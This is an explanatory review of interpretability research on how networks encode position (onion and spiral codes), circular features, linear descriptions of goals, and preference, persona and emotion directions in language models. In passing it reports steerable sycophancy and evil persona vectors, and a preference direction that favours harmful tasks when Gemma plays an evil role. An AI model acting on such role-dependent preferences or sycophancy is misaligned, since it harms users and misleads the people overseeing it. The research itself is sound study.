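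The onion featurizer is much more complicated than a single direction because it needs a vector for every symbol, a rule for the scales, and a probe that reads the positions in order. But it lets an analyst change the third symbol without changing the others, even though all the symbols lie in the same part of the space.

### Small networks, one task

Csordás and colleagues found onions only in small networks trained to repeat random lists. In networks with 512 or more channels, a separate subspace for each position explained the results well, so the onion seems to arise when a network lacks room for those subspaces. The repeat task also suits the onion unusually well, because the network only has to read the list in order (or in reverse, if the last item is the largest). The network can't read the fifth item from an onion without going through the first four, so an onion would be much less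 useful for a task that requires looking up items in any order.

Precision also limits how much an onion can hold. A single number in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, has eight significant binary digits, which is enough for eight tokens of the toy code but not nine. The researchers found that networks still learned onions easily in this format. They suggest that the real networks manage this because many channels store the same symbols redundantly. They don't know an onion's actual capacity.

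They still expected similar codes in other networks, and thought transformers and state-space models (recurrent networks designed to use less computation than transformers) might develop them too, but they tested neither. Other gated recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, can close their gates in the same way. Large language models have far more channels, but they also have to fit an enormous number of features into the residual stream, so the pressure to share directions could be just as strong.

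Transformers rescale their activations, which would destroy a code that used the length of a single vector. This is less of a problem for an onion representation, which depends on the relative sizes of the tokens within one sum. Doubling or halving the whole sum leaves the first token the largest.

### From onion to spiral

In the closest follow-up, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied an LSTM with 128 units that repeats English words from their phonemes (speech sounds). They isolated each phoneme's contribution by subtracting the network's state before the phoneme from its state after. The contributions became smaller towards the end of a word, as in an onion representation. They stayed about the same size in untrained networks, so the trained network had learned this pattern.

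The direction of a phoneme's contribution also changed with its position. Contributions at neighbouring positions were similar, but those at distant positions were nearly perpendicular. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral, in which each contribution shrinks and rotates by a fixed angle per position. They compared it with the earlier hypotheses by editing single phonemes and checking whether the network produced the whole intended word.

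| Edit | Result is a made-up word | Result is a real word |
|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 10% |
| One subspace per pair | 17% | 23% |
| Onion | 63% | 90% |
| Spiral | 72% | 93% |

The spiral's advantage was mostly at the fourth position and later, where an onion's scales are small and close together. When Momeni and colleagues added rotation to a scale that only shrinks, accuracy rose from 64% to 72%, but when they added it to the original onion formula, accuracy fell from 65% to 62%. They take this as support for the spiral, which combines rotation with steady shrinking. I would give the drop little weight, because the combined formula could have matched the original by setting the rotation to zero, so the training of the edit must have gone slightly wrong. The spiral also doesn't capture everything, since a looser formula that didn't tie the positions to any curve reached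 78%, compared with 73% for the spiral in the same test.

Some failures have more to do with English than with geometry, because many of the made-up words contained sequences that no English word has. Excluding words with an unfamiliar run of three phonemes raised the spiral's accuracy from 72% to 87%. This effect can't occur with random lists.

Rotation makes the code closer to linear. Suppose the first token lies along (1, 0) and the second, at half the scale, has turned by 30 degrees to (0.43, 0.25). The reading vector (0, 4) gives zero for the first token and recovers the second exactly, but it makes any noise four times larger. After a turn of 90 degrees, (0, 2) would be enough. A strict onion and a set of separate directions are thus the two ends of a range. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the angle grows towards 90 degrees in larger networks. Such growth would fit the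 change Csordás and colleagues saw as their GRUs grew.

Momeni and colleagues also looked for the pattern in recordings from the auditory cortex of people listening to short sentences. Later in a word, the response changed less from one phoneme to the next, even among phonemes that were about equally predictable. But this is only a correlation, and they didn't have enough data to look for rotation.

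### State-space models and transformers

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct test for onion representations in state-space models or transformers. The GRU study is the only entry on them in the September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues. Related work on other architectures addresses somewhat different questions.

The closest result for state-space models comes from Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*. They trained very small recurrent networks to repeat each input after a fixed delay. In a network with linear recurrence, including their simple state-space models, the same matrix multiplies the state at every step, so an input that arrived s steps ago has been multiplied by it s times. With a two-dimensional state, the stored inputs shrank and rotated as they aged, tracing a spiral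 into the origin.

The newest input is the largest in this spiral, whereas the oldest is the largest in the GRU's onion. The network rotates each input to line up with the output direction when that input is due, rather than peeling off layers. Because inputs vary in strength, length reflects both strength and age, so a strong input at the wrong age can produce the same output as a weaker one at the right age. Networks with nonlinear recurrence reduced this problem by dropping old inputs abruptly. Sharma and colleagues assumed from the start that features are directions and did not test for an onion.

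The experiments did show the same competition between features for limited space. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a nonlinear network with two units maintained five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps, and only one with longer delays.

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025), Arora, Rathi and colleagues intervened on larger state-space models such as Mamba. The models read letter-number pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9" and then had to give the number paired with "C". The researchers traced where each model links a letter to its number, but didn't examine whether scale marks position, as it does in an onion representation. The task would be a poor test for that anyway, because the model has to be able to retrieve any pair directly.

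Onion representations are still sums with one term for each item in its position, and there is better evidence for this property in transformers. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) successfully approximated activations as such sums in GRUs, feed-forward networks and transformers trained to copy, reverse or interleave short lists of letters, and in seven large language models. They could also replace one term with another and get the output they predicted. Across 31 kinds of edit to GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, the average success rate was 90%.

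Each of these terms multiplies every entry of the item's vector by every entry of the vector for its position. If the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a linear function can recover every item. In the toy onion, the position vectors are the numbers 1, ½ and ¼, which are multiples of one another, so a linear function can't recover every item. The sum has the same form in both cases, and swapping a term works in both, so to find out whether a language model uses scale to mark position, researchers would have to compare one word's contributions at several positions, as Momeni and colleagues did for phonemes.

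## What a goal written as a weighted sum of directions can express

Nobody knows yet whether language models mark position by scale, but we can already work out how such a code would affect a linear description of a goal. We can do the same for circular features. In both cases, the effect depends on which parts of the activation the goal uses. The weighted-sum form comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers originally used it to describe the world rather than a network's activations.

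### Rewards on states, goals on activations

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal as a reward function R(s, a, s′) of the environment's current state, the agent's action and the next state. In its example, the designer wants a mouse in a maze to go to the cheese. During training the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well. Both goals are functions of the maze, so anyone who can see the maze can compute both scores without looking inside the mouse.

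A goal defined on what the network represents is instead a function of its activations. The two kinds of goal can give different values when the network is mistaken. If the mouse mistakes a yellow tile for cheese, the environment reward for reaching the tile is zero, but a goal that puts weight on the "cheese" reading counts it as a success. They can also differ when the network misses a distinction. If real and plastic cheese produce identical activations, every function of the activations gives both the same value, although a reward defined on the maze can give them different values.

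There may be no single correct list of states to start from. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) argues that biological agents typically have no ground-truth state representation, because how they divide up the world depends on the goal they are pursuing. If trained networks are similar, an analyst can't determine the features first and then use them to find the goal.

### Features chosen in advance

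Ng and Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The task is to work backwards from an agent's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the state. For driving, one number might indicate whether the car has just hit another car, and another whether it is in the middle lane. The unknown weights determine how the driver trades these off.

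Because the reward is a sum, so is its total over time. With a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, the expected total is

w · μ, where μ = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + ...]

For example, with γ = 0.5, a car that is in the middle lane only at steps 0 and 2 has a total of 1.25 for that feature. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for weights under which the expert earns more reward than every policy (way of acting) found so far, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until no weights give the expert a clear advantage. A policy whose feature totals are within ε of the expert's also collects a reward within ε of the expert's, for any true weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The algorithm therefore does not need to recover the expert's actual goal.

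Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the features fixed and let the weights change from task to task. An animal might value water more when thirsty and food more when hungry, while the features "water" and "food" stay the same. An agent that has learned a policy's expected feature totals, which they call successor features, can evaluate that policy on a new task just by multiplying those totals by the new weights.

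They also point out that the formula alone can express any reward, since one of the features could be the reward itself. It restricts the possible rewards only once someone fixes the features. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) describes this restriction as a practical limitation of the method. Researchers still assume rewards of this form, for example in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

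One of Abbeel and Ng's experiments shows how much the choice of features matters. They divided a 128 by 128 grid into 64 regions and used one feature per region, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. A weighted sum of these features can give each region any reward. If the features had been the two coordinates of a position, the reward could only have varied linearly across the grid, so at least one corner would always have had the highest reward.

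In these methods the designer can choose features that suit the reward, or train a network to supply them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments* (2016) takes the second approach, learning features whose weighted sum approximates the reward. An analyst who studies a finished network has to find the features that are already there. If any function of the activations may count as a feature, "the goal is linear" is true of every goal, because the analyst could train a probe on the goal itself and use its output as the feature. The claim can be false if only directions in the activation space count.

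### Preferences on the weekday circle

Suppose a scheduling assistant prefers some weekdays to others, and its goal reads only the plane that contains the weekday circle. This is a made-up example and not an experimental result, but the arithmetic holds for any goal of this kind. A day at angle θ lies at (cos θ, sin θ), and a weighted sum of the two coordinates is

w₁ cos θ + w₂ sin θ = A cos(θ − φ)

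A is the length of the weight vector (w₁, w₂) and φ is its angle. A cosine has one peak and one trough, so whatever the weights, the score is highest at φ and falls steadily on both sides until it reaches its lowest point on the opposite side of the circle. The table shows the scores for seven evenly spaced days with A = 1.

| Day | φ at Wednesday | φ halfway between Monday and Thursday |
|---|---|---|
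| Monday | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Wednesday | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Thursday | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Friday | −0.22 | −0.62 |
| Saturday | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| Sunday | −0.90 | −0.62 |

A goal that favours Wednesday also favours Tuesday and Thursday, though less, and strongly disfavours the weekend. It can't make Monday and Thursday joint favourites, because weights that favour them equally score Tuesday and Wednesday much higher than either, and reversing the signs makes Saturday the favourite.

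No other weights would work. The straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the line from Tuesday to Saturday. The score at the crossing point is a weighted average of Monday's and Thursday's scores, and also of Tuesday's and Saturday's, so Monday and Thursday can't both score higher than both of the others. The argument depends only on the order of the days around the ring, so it also applies to the slightly uneven rings in real models.

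Ordinary reward functions have a similar limit. A Markov reward depends only on the current step. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reviews a proof that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. For example, suppose an agent passes through two rooms, turns left or right in each, and should turn the same way both times. If each turn earns a fixed reward, the combined reward for left-left and right-right equals the combined reward for left-right and right-left, so the two matching routes can't both earn more than both mixed ones.

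### More dimensions remove the limit

The restriction comes from the plane, and a weighted sum may read other dimensions too. Suppose the model also represents each day on a circle that goes round twice a week and another that goes round three times, like the finer waves in the month representations. A weighted sum of these six coordinates and a constant can produce

(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ + 2 cos 3Δ) / 7,

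where Δ is the angle from a chosen day. This is 1 on the chosen day and 0 on the other six. On the neighbouring day, for example, the bracket is 1 + 2(0.62 − 0.22 − 0.90) = 0. Adding one such term for Monday and one for Thursday gives exactly the shared preference that the plane ruled out, and any other seven scores are possible in the same way.

The waves are convenient but not required, because a weighted sum plus a constant can give any seven scores to any seven points that span six dimensions. There are 128 ways to divide the days into favoured and unfavoured. The table, calculated with a standard counting formula, shows how many of these a weighted sum with a cut-off can express as dimensions are added, assuming the points have no special alignments.

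| Dimensions that the goal reads | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions it can express, out of 128 | 14 | 44 | 84 | 114 | 126 | 128 |

A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and the seven weekdays very probably span six of them, so finding the circle doesn't prove that a linear description of the goal fails. The limit applies only if the goal depends only on position in the circle's plane, which a separate experiment would have to establish. An analyst can also impose the limit by accident. The circular probe that Engels and colleagues used keeps two numbers per activation, so a weighted sum of its outputs can express at most 44 of the 128 ways to divide the weekdays into two groups, even if the network's own goal has no such restriction.

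The extra dimensions may still be hard to use. If the third circle has a tenth of the radius of the first, its weights must be ten times as large to have the same effect, which also amplifies any noise in those dimensions tenfold. Other information, such as time of day in Llama, also lies outside the plane, so a score that uses more dimensions to favour Monday and Thursday might also favour mornings.

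No fixed number of dimensions is enough to express every preference over a feature with a continuous range of values, such as hue. For example, with three pairs of waves, a score around the colour circle can have at most three peaks.

### When context moves the score

A goal may also involve a cut-off, such as "act only if the Wednesday score is above 0.8". On the ideal circle, only Wednesday passes. If the preceding text shifts all seven days by 0.3 in Wednesday's direction, Wednesday scores 1.30 and Tuesday and Thursday score 0.92, so all three pass. If the text shifts them by 0.3 in the opposite direction, Wednesday scores 0.70 and no day passes. Shifts of this size are common in the web text that Gupta and colleagues examined.

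A shift shared by all the days doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't affect a choice among days within one text, though it does affect cut-offs and comparisons between texts. If another direction represents the size of the shift, a linear description can correct for it by subtracting that direction's value.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a more serious problem. They fitted a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They included prompts declaring an "opposite day" in the training examples so that the direction would not simply track the answer the model was about to give. They then replayed a conversation about the model's own consciousness. On related questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", the yes and no answers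 swapped sides along the direction, while answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. The same happened with a conversation about chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god.

A goal with a fixed positive weight on this direction would favour opposite answers to the same question at the start and end of the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be representing what is true for the role it is playing. A science-fiction story clearly framed as fiction had a much weaker effect. If the suggestion is right, the direction could have a stable meaning, but "factual" would be the wrong name for it. This example doesn't involve curvature, so adding dimensions would not fix the problem.

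### A goal about the third item

For a magnitude code, extra dimensions may not help either. In a strict onion representation, each symbol has one vector, and position only changes its scale. If v(a) is the score that a set of weights gives to symbol a's vector, the score of a three-item list with scales 1, ½ and ¼ is

v(first item) + ½ v(second item) + ¼ v(third item)

Suppose the network's goal is for the third item to be "d". A weighted sum can reward this only by making v(d) larger, but then "d" in first place adds four times as much to the sum as "d" in third. The weights can favour some symbols over others, but the scales fix how much each position counts. As Csordás and colleagues put it, any direction cuts across several layers of the onion. Adding dimensions gives more freedom in choosing v but doesn't change the scales.

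With the two symbols +1 and −1 stored in a single number h, a peeling procedure can state the goal in one line:

third item = sign(h − a − ½b), where a = sign(h) and b = sign(h − a)

The formula is short, but each step depends on the result of the one before, and no list of weights has that structure.

The obstacle is weaker in networks that also rotate a symbol's vector from one position to the next, as the phoneme network seems to do. It disappears in large recurrent networks that give each position its own subspace, so that "d in third place" has its own direction.

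### Richer descriptions and what they cost

A weighted sum makes a prediction that is easy to test. Adding a vector v to an activation h changes the score by

w · (h + v) − w · h = w · v,

whatever h was. If the network's preferences follow the sum, the same edit should shift them by the same amount in every context. Richer descriptions give up some of this.

The smallest step beyond a weighted sum is to score a whole subspace with a nonlinear function of its coordinates. For the weekday plane, with coordinates x and y, one could add the terms x² − y² and 2xy, which equal cos 2θ and sin 2θ on the circle. This gives the analyst four weights to find instead of two. With suitable weights and a constant, Monday and Thursday score 0.78, Friday and Sunday 0.32, Tuesday and Wednesday 0.08, and Saturday −0.36, so the plane alone can now express the preference for Monday and Thursday. But the effect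 of an edit now depends on the starting point, and the vectors' length can change the ranking. If all the days shrink to less than about 11% of their usual radius, the squared terms become so small that Tuesday and Wednesday score highest. The analyst therefore has to know whether a shorter vector means less certainty about the day or something else.

One can also define the score directly on a curve or surface, with one value for each position. For weekdays, this is a list of seven numbers. For colours, it requires a fitted surface, a rule that gives every hue a score, and a way to assign activations slightly off the surface to positions on it. Scores between measured points are interpolated, and in the weekday case Gupta and colleagues found little sign that the model uses the points between weekdays. A fair test would leave some colours out of the fit, steer the network to them, and check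 whether its choices match the predicted scores.

Procedures are the most general option. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reducing every goal to a reward function is insufficient, both for people who specify goals and for agents that set their own tasks. Abel and Ho list several richer goal languages. Temporal logic can express goals about order, such as visiting one place before another, and reward programs compute a score with ordinary code. Both can express things that a Markov reward can't. This doesn't always make planning harder. Temporal logic still allows dynamic programming, the standard method of calculating a state's value from the values of the states that follow it.

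The peeling procedure for the recurrent networks has many more parts to fit than a single direction does. It is also hard to refute, because onion edits worked even in large networks that don't need onion representations. More flexible descriptions fit more networks, so a good fit is weaker evidence about any one network. A procedure can still make specific predictions if the analyst states them beforehand, for example that changing the third item will change the network's preference but changing the first two will not.

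### The case for staying linear

Many questions about a network's goals concern one fixed property, and a single direction is often enough to answer them. An analyst who wants to know whether the assistant favours weekend meetings can point φ halfway between Saturday and Sunday. Both days then score 0.90 and no other day scores above 0.22, so a cut-off at 0.5 separates them even though the days of the week form a circle. The same method works for any single day or run of neighbouring days.

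Weighted sums also predict some behaviour well. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) scored objects in a maze by their colour and shape. In about 88% of clear-cut cases, the scores correctly predicted which of two objects a trained agent would reach more often. A version with terms for pairs of features did worse, though Brown and Young had simplified it in other ways to limit its parameters. They chose the features themselves and built the mazes from independent colours and shapes, which suits a weighted sum. They caution that goals in other settings may not decompose so neatly.

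An imperfect linear description can also be good enough. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the true reward differs slightly from a weighted sum, their method's performance falls only in proportion to the largest error over all states. A good average fit doesn't provide this guarantee. If the true goal gives Monday and Thursday 1 and the other days 0, the weighted sum in the weekday plane that minimizes average squared error gives Monday and Thursday 0.31 and Tuesday and Wednesday 0.40. An analyst who relied on that fit would wrongly expect the assistant to book Tuesdays and Wednesdays.

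## Searches for goals and motives inside trained networks

A linear description of a network's goals or motives can only be good enough if the network has some. Researchers have looked for goals in agents that act in mazes and games, and for preferences, personalities and emotions in language models. They could often read or change behaviour with a single direction, although this doesn't always mean that the direction was the goal.

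### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, October 2023) examined an agent that earlier researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the corner.

The researchers recorded what the agent did in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A goal description with one fixed weight for the cheese and another for the corner would predict the same choice in every maze, so the description would also need at least some terms for distance.

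About halfway through the network, the activations consist of 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, each laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these grids had high values at the location of the cheese. When they replaced these grids with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

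Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to 5.5 could also redirect the agent. It often went to the matching part of the maze, though less reliably when that part was far from its usual route to the corner. On a score for how readily the agent takes the path to a target, editing one grid gave 0.647 and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the cheese's location must also affect the agent's decision through other parts of the network.

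This representation is a map in which each place has its own activation, and therefore its own direction. A weighted sum can therefore give any place any value, as with the 64 regions in Abbeel and Ng's grid. But the edit probably changes where the network represents the cheese, not how strongly it favours cheese. An analyst who redirects an agent this way has found an input to its goal, but still has to find out what makes the agent approach cheese.

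### A probe that reads but doesn't steer

*Searching for Goals* describes a less successful attempt. The researchers trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which the agent fights monsters, gathers resources and makes tools. They then trained linear probes to predict which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's raw observations. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

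The researchers concluded that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The comparison between probes is weak evidence for this. What the agent sees and carries usually makes the best next step obvious, so a probe on the observations is already accurate. A probe on the activations could do little better, even if the agent does keep a separate record of its goal. The failed steering is stronger evidence, but the researchers steered with reading directions, which can differ from writing directions, as with "cat" and "happy".

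They had more success changing the network's weights. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained copy. The researchers suspect that the transplants strengthened reflexes, such as attacking a nearby cow, and did not redirect any long-term planning. The experiment is also weak evidence about how the original agent stored its goals, because the transplanted weights came from training on the new rewards.

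### Subgoals in models that predict agents

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes could read subgoals from networks trained to predict the next action of agents. The agents visited coloured locations in a particular order, but the training data did not include the order. One network was a transformer for a grid world, and the other was a state-space model for a simulated four-legged robot.

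In the grid world, linear probes could predict which location the agent was heading for, with confidence that rose as the agent's moves gave more evidence. The network therefore represented another agent's subgoal. When the network's predictions control the agent, the same information can guide the network's own actions.

To change the subgoal, the researchers did not add a fixed vector. They trained a separate matrix U for each subgoal and changed the activation e to

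e + Ue

The size and direction of this change depend on the activation. Suppose (1, 0) means "go to red" and (0, 1) means "go to blue". Adding the fixed vector (−1, 1) turns red into blue, but it also turns blue into (−1, 2). Multiplying the activation by a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), then adding the result to the activation, turns red into blue and leaves blue unchanged.

Kobayashi and colleagues could make the networks complete longer tasks that combined the subgoals in new ways by switching these matrices on in the right order. They had trained the matrices on better demonstrations than those first used to train the networks, so the extra training may explain some of the success. The result shows that a linear map for each subgoal is enough, but not whether a fixed vector would also have worked.

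The matrices worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still read the subgoal at the last layer. By then, there may be too few layers left to turn a new subgoal into movements.

### One score per object

Behaviour can also suggest that an agent ranks its options on a single scale. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects with particular colours and shapes, either in one stage or in two stages with different targets. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object one score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

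1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, for example, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit this model.

The scores also reflected the agents' training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents kept some preference for features of their first target after training on a second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second target's new feature.

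Brown and Young studied behaviour and did not read any activations. A network could store colours on a curved surface, compute a value for each one, and still produce choices that fit a single scale.

### A preference vector in language models

The closest match to a linear goal description in a language model comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and let the models choose which one to do. From the choices, they estimated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, a number that is higher for tasks the model chooses more often. They then trained a probe to predict the utility from the activation x at the end of the task prompt:

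utility ≈ w · x + b

On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data, the correlations on that topic were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe on a separate model that only encodes the text did worse, so the content of the tasks doesn't fully explain the result.

The direction w also controlled Gemma's choices. The researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As they varied the strength from −6% to +6% of the typical activation length, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. Random directions had no effect. As with the subgoals, steering and reading worked best in different places, with steering peaking at layer 23 and the probe generalising best at layer 32.

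A single direction was enough here, but the probe's target was the finished utility, so the experiment shows that the model has something like a score without showing how the model calculates it. The calculation could still use curved features earlier in the network. For example, a scheduling assistant that favoured Mondays and Thursdays could use a nonlinear calculation to get each day's score from the weekday circle, then write the score along one direction.

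When Gilg and colleagues steered only one of two harmless tasks, lowering its score could completely control the model's choice, but raising it gave the task only a small boost. The two effects should be about equal if the choice depends only on the difference between the tasks' scores. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most such tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise their scores.

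They also instructed Gemma to play an evil character and scored tasks along the same direction. By default, harmless tasks scored 4.52 higher on average than harmful tasks on the same topics, but in the evil role the harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares this direction with the factuality direction studied by Lampinen and colleagues, and suggests that both represent the view of the character the model is playing.

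The probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with the evil character's utilities, though the default assistant's utilities were a worse predictor, with a correlation of −0.15. An analyst could therefore use w to see what the model currently favours, but would need to know which role the model was playing before treating the result as a lasting goal.

### Directions for personality traits

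Persona vectors are steering vectors for personality traits. Each is the model's average activation while it writes with the trait, minus its average activation while it writes with the opposite trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed the vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model.

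Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Even these early vectors could bring out the trait in the finished chat model. The traits developed at different rates. The "evil" vector reached its full effect early, while the "humorous" one had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Moving 10 units along such a vector moves the activation 3 units along the final vector and about 9.5 units perpendicular to it. Steering can therefore succeed with a vector that is mostly perpendicular to the final one. Different ways of prompting for a trait produced vectors that all worked but brought out different aspects of the trait.

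Refusal is another example. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found that steering a model along distinct directions can produce nearly the same behaviour.

If several directions can produce a trait, successful steering with one of them doesn't show that the trait is one-dimensional. These experiments didn't test whether a plane or curve would describe the traits better. A trait such as humour is also closer to a style than to a goal, since it need not involve pursuing an outcome.

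### Emotions on a line, a ring or a V

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how excited or calm they are). An influential model from 1980 arranges emotions in a ring on these two axes. More recently, researchers have often preferred a V shape, because very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions both tend to be higher in arousal than neutral ones.

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), they found 171 representations of emotion concepts that affect the model's output. Each is a direction they derived from stories about a particular emotion. When they applied PCA to the 171 directions, the first axis roughly followed valence and the second followed arousal.

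Others have since tried to reproduce this arrangement. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used a version of Gemma 2 27B with no chat training. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) covers six versions of Gemma 2, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) adds two other models. The table shows the correlations between the two PCA axes and human ratings.

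| Model | First axis and valence | Second axis and arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, before chat training | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Six Gemma 2 models | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B | up to 0.76 and 0.83 | up to 0.45 |

Valence lies close to the main axis in all of these models, but arousal is less stable. Hollowell found the correlation of 0.67 only in late layers and only with all 171 emotions, and doesn't count it as a replication. In the last two models, the result for arousal depended on which model wrote the stories.

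Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. They computed a vector for each of 27 emotions from labelled texts and compared the vectors with the models' own ratings of the emotion words. In Llama, the first PCA axis had a correlation of up to 0.89 with valence, but no single axis had a correlation above 0.54 with arousal. Weighted sums of several axes raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

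A weighted sum of PCA axes is still a single direction, so arousal needs only one dimension, though not one that PCA picks out. Some of the improvement will come from fitting several weights to just 27 emotions. The axes did carry over to a list of 44,728 separate words, with correlations of 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal.

The emotions form a rough ring in the plane of these two directions. Sun and colleagues measured its roundness by dividing the emotions' average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect circle would have an infinite score, and points spread evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.83. Llama scored 4.08, and the two Qwen models scored 3.13 and 2.76. So the ring is fairly clear in Llama, but the Qwen scores are close to that of a filled disc.

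Two dimensions help to describe emotions, because anger and sadness are both unpleasant but differ in arousal. Steering the models along the arousal direction changed the emotional tone of their text, and also how often they declined requests and agreed with users' opinions. Sun and colleagues suggest that this steering works partly through the emotional associations of individual words. If so, it may change which words the models are likely to produce without changing any underlying motive.

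All this steering was along straight lines. Yet pushing Llama in the pleasant direction raised the arousal of its text by 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, and pushing it in the opposite direction also raised arousal, by 0.22. In a linear system, opposite pushes would have opposite effects. The result fits the V shape, in which arousal rises on both sides of neutral.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that representations of emotions form a V in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Positive emotions lie along one arm and negative emotions along the other, with neutral near the point where the arms meet. To measure the distance between each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its accuracy as the distance.

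Choi and Weber compared flat maps of these distances with maps from a method that can unroll a curve. In one dimension, the unrolled map was clearly better at keeping neighbouring emotions together. With two or more dimensions, the difference almost disappeared. A curve therefore describes these emotions better than a line, but a plane describes them about as well as a curve. They call the nonlinearity modest and consider a linear approximation good enough for most analysis.

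Even a plane leaves out much of the structure. In Gemma, the distances between the 20 emotions were spread over an effective 17 dimensions, out of a possible 19. The method may partly explain this high number. The classifiers were more than 90% accurate on average, which makes most emotions look about equally far apart, and 20 equally distant points fill 19 dimensions evenly.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method used to find these directions can't separate an emotion from the situations in which it usually occurs. A "desperation" direction, for instance, might represent having few options left. The paper cites Anthropic's own tests, in which the emotion readings on preferred tasks correlated with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) but not consistently with valence (−0.14 to 0.22). If the readings measured how much a model likes a task, we would expect them to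 correlate more strongly with valence.

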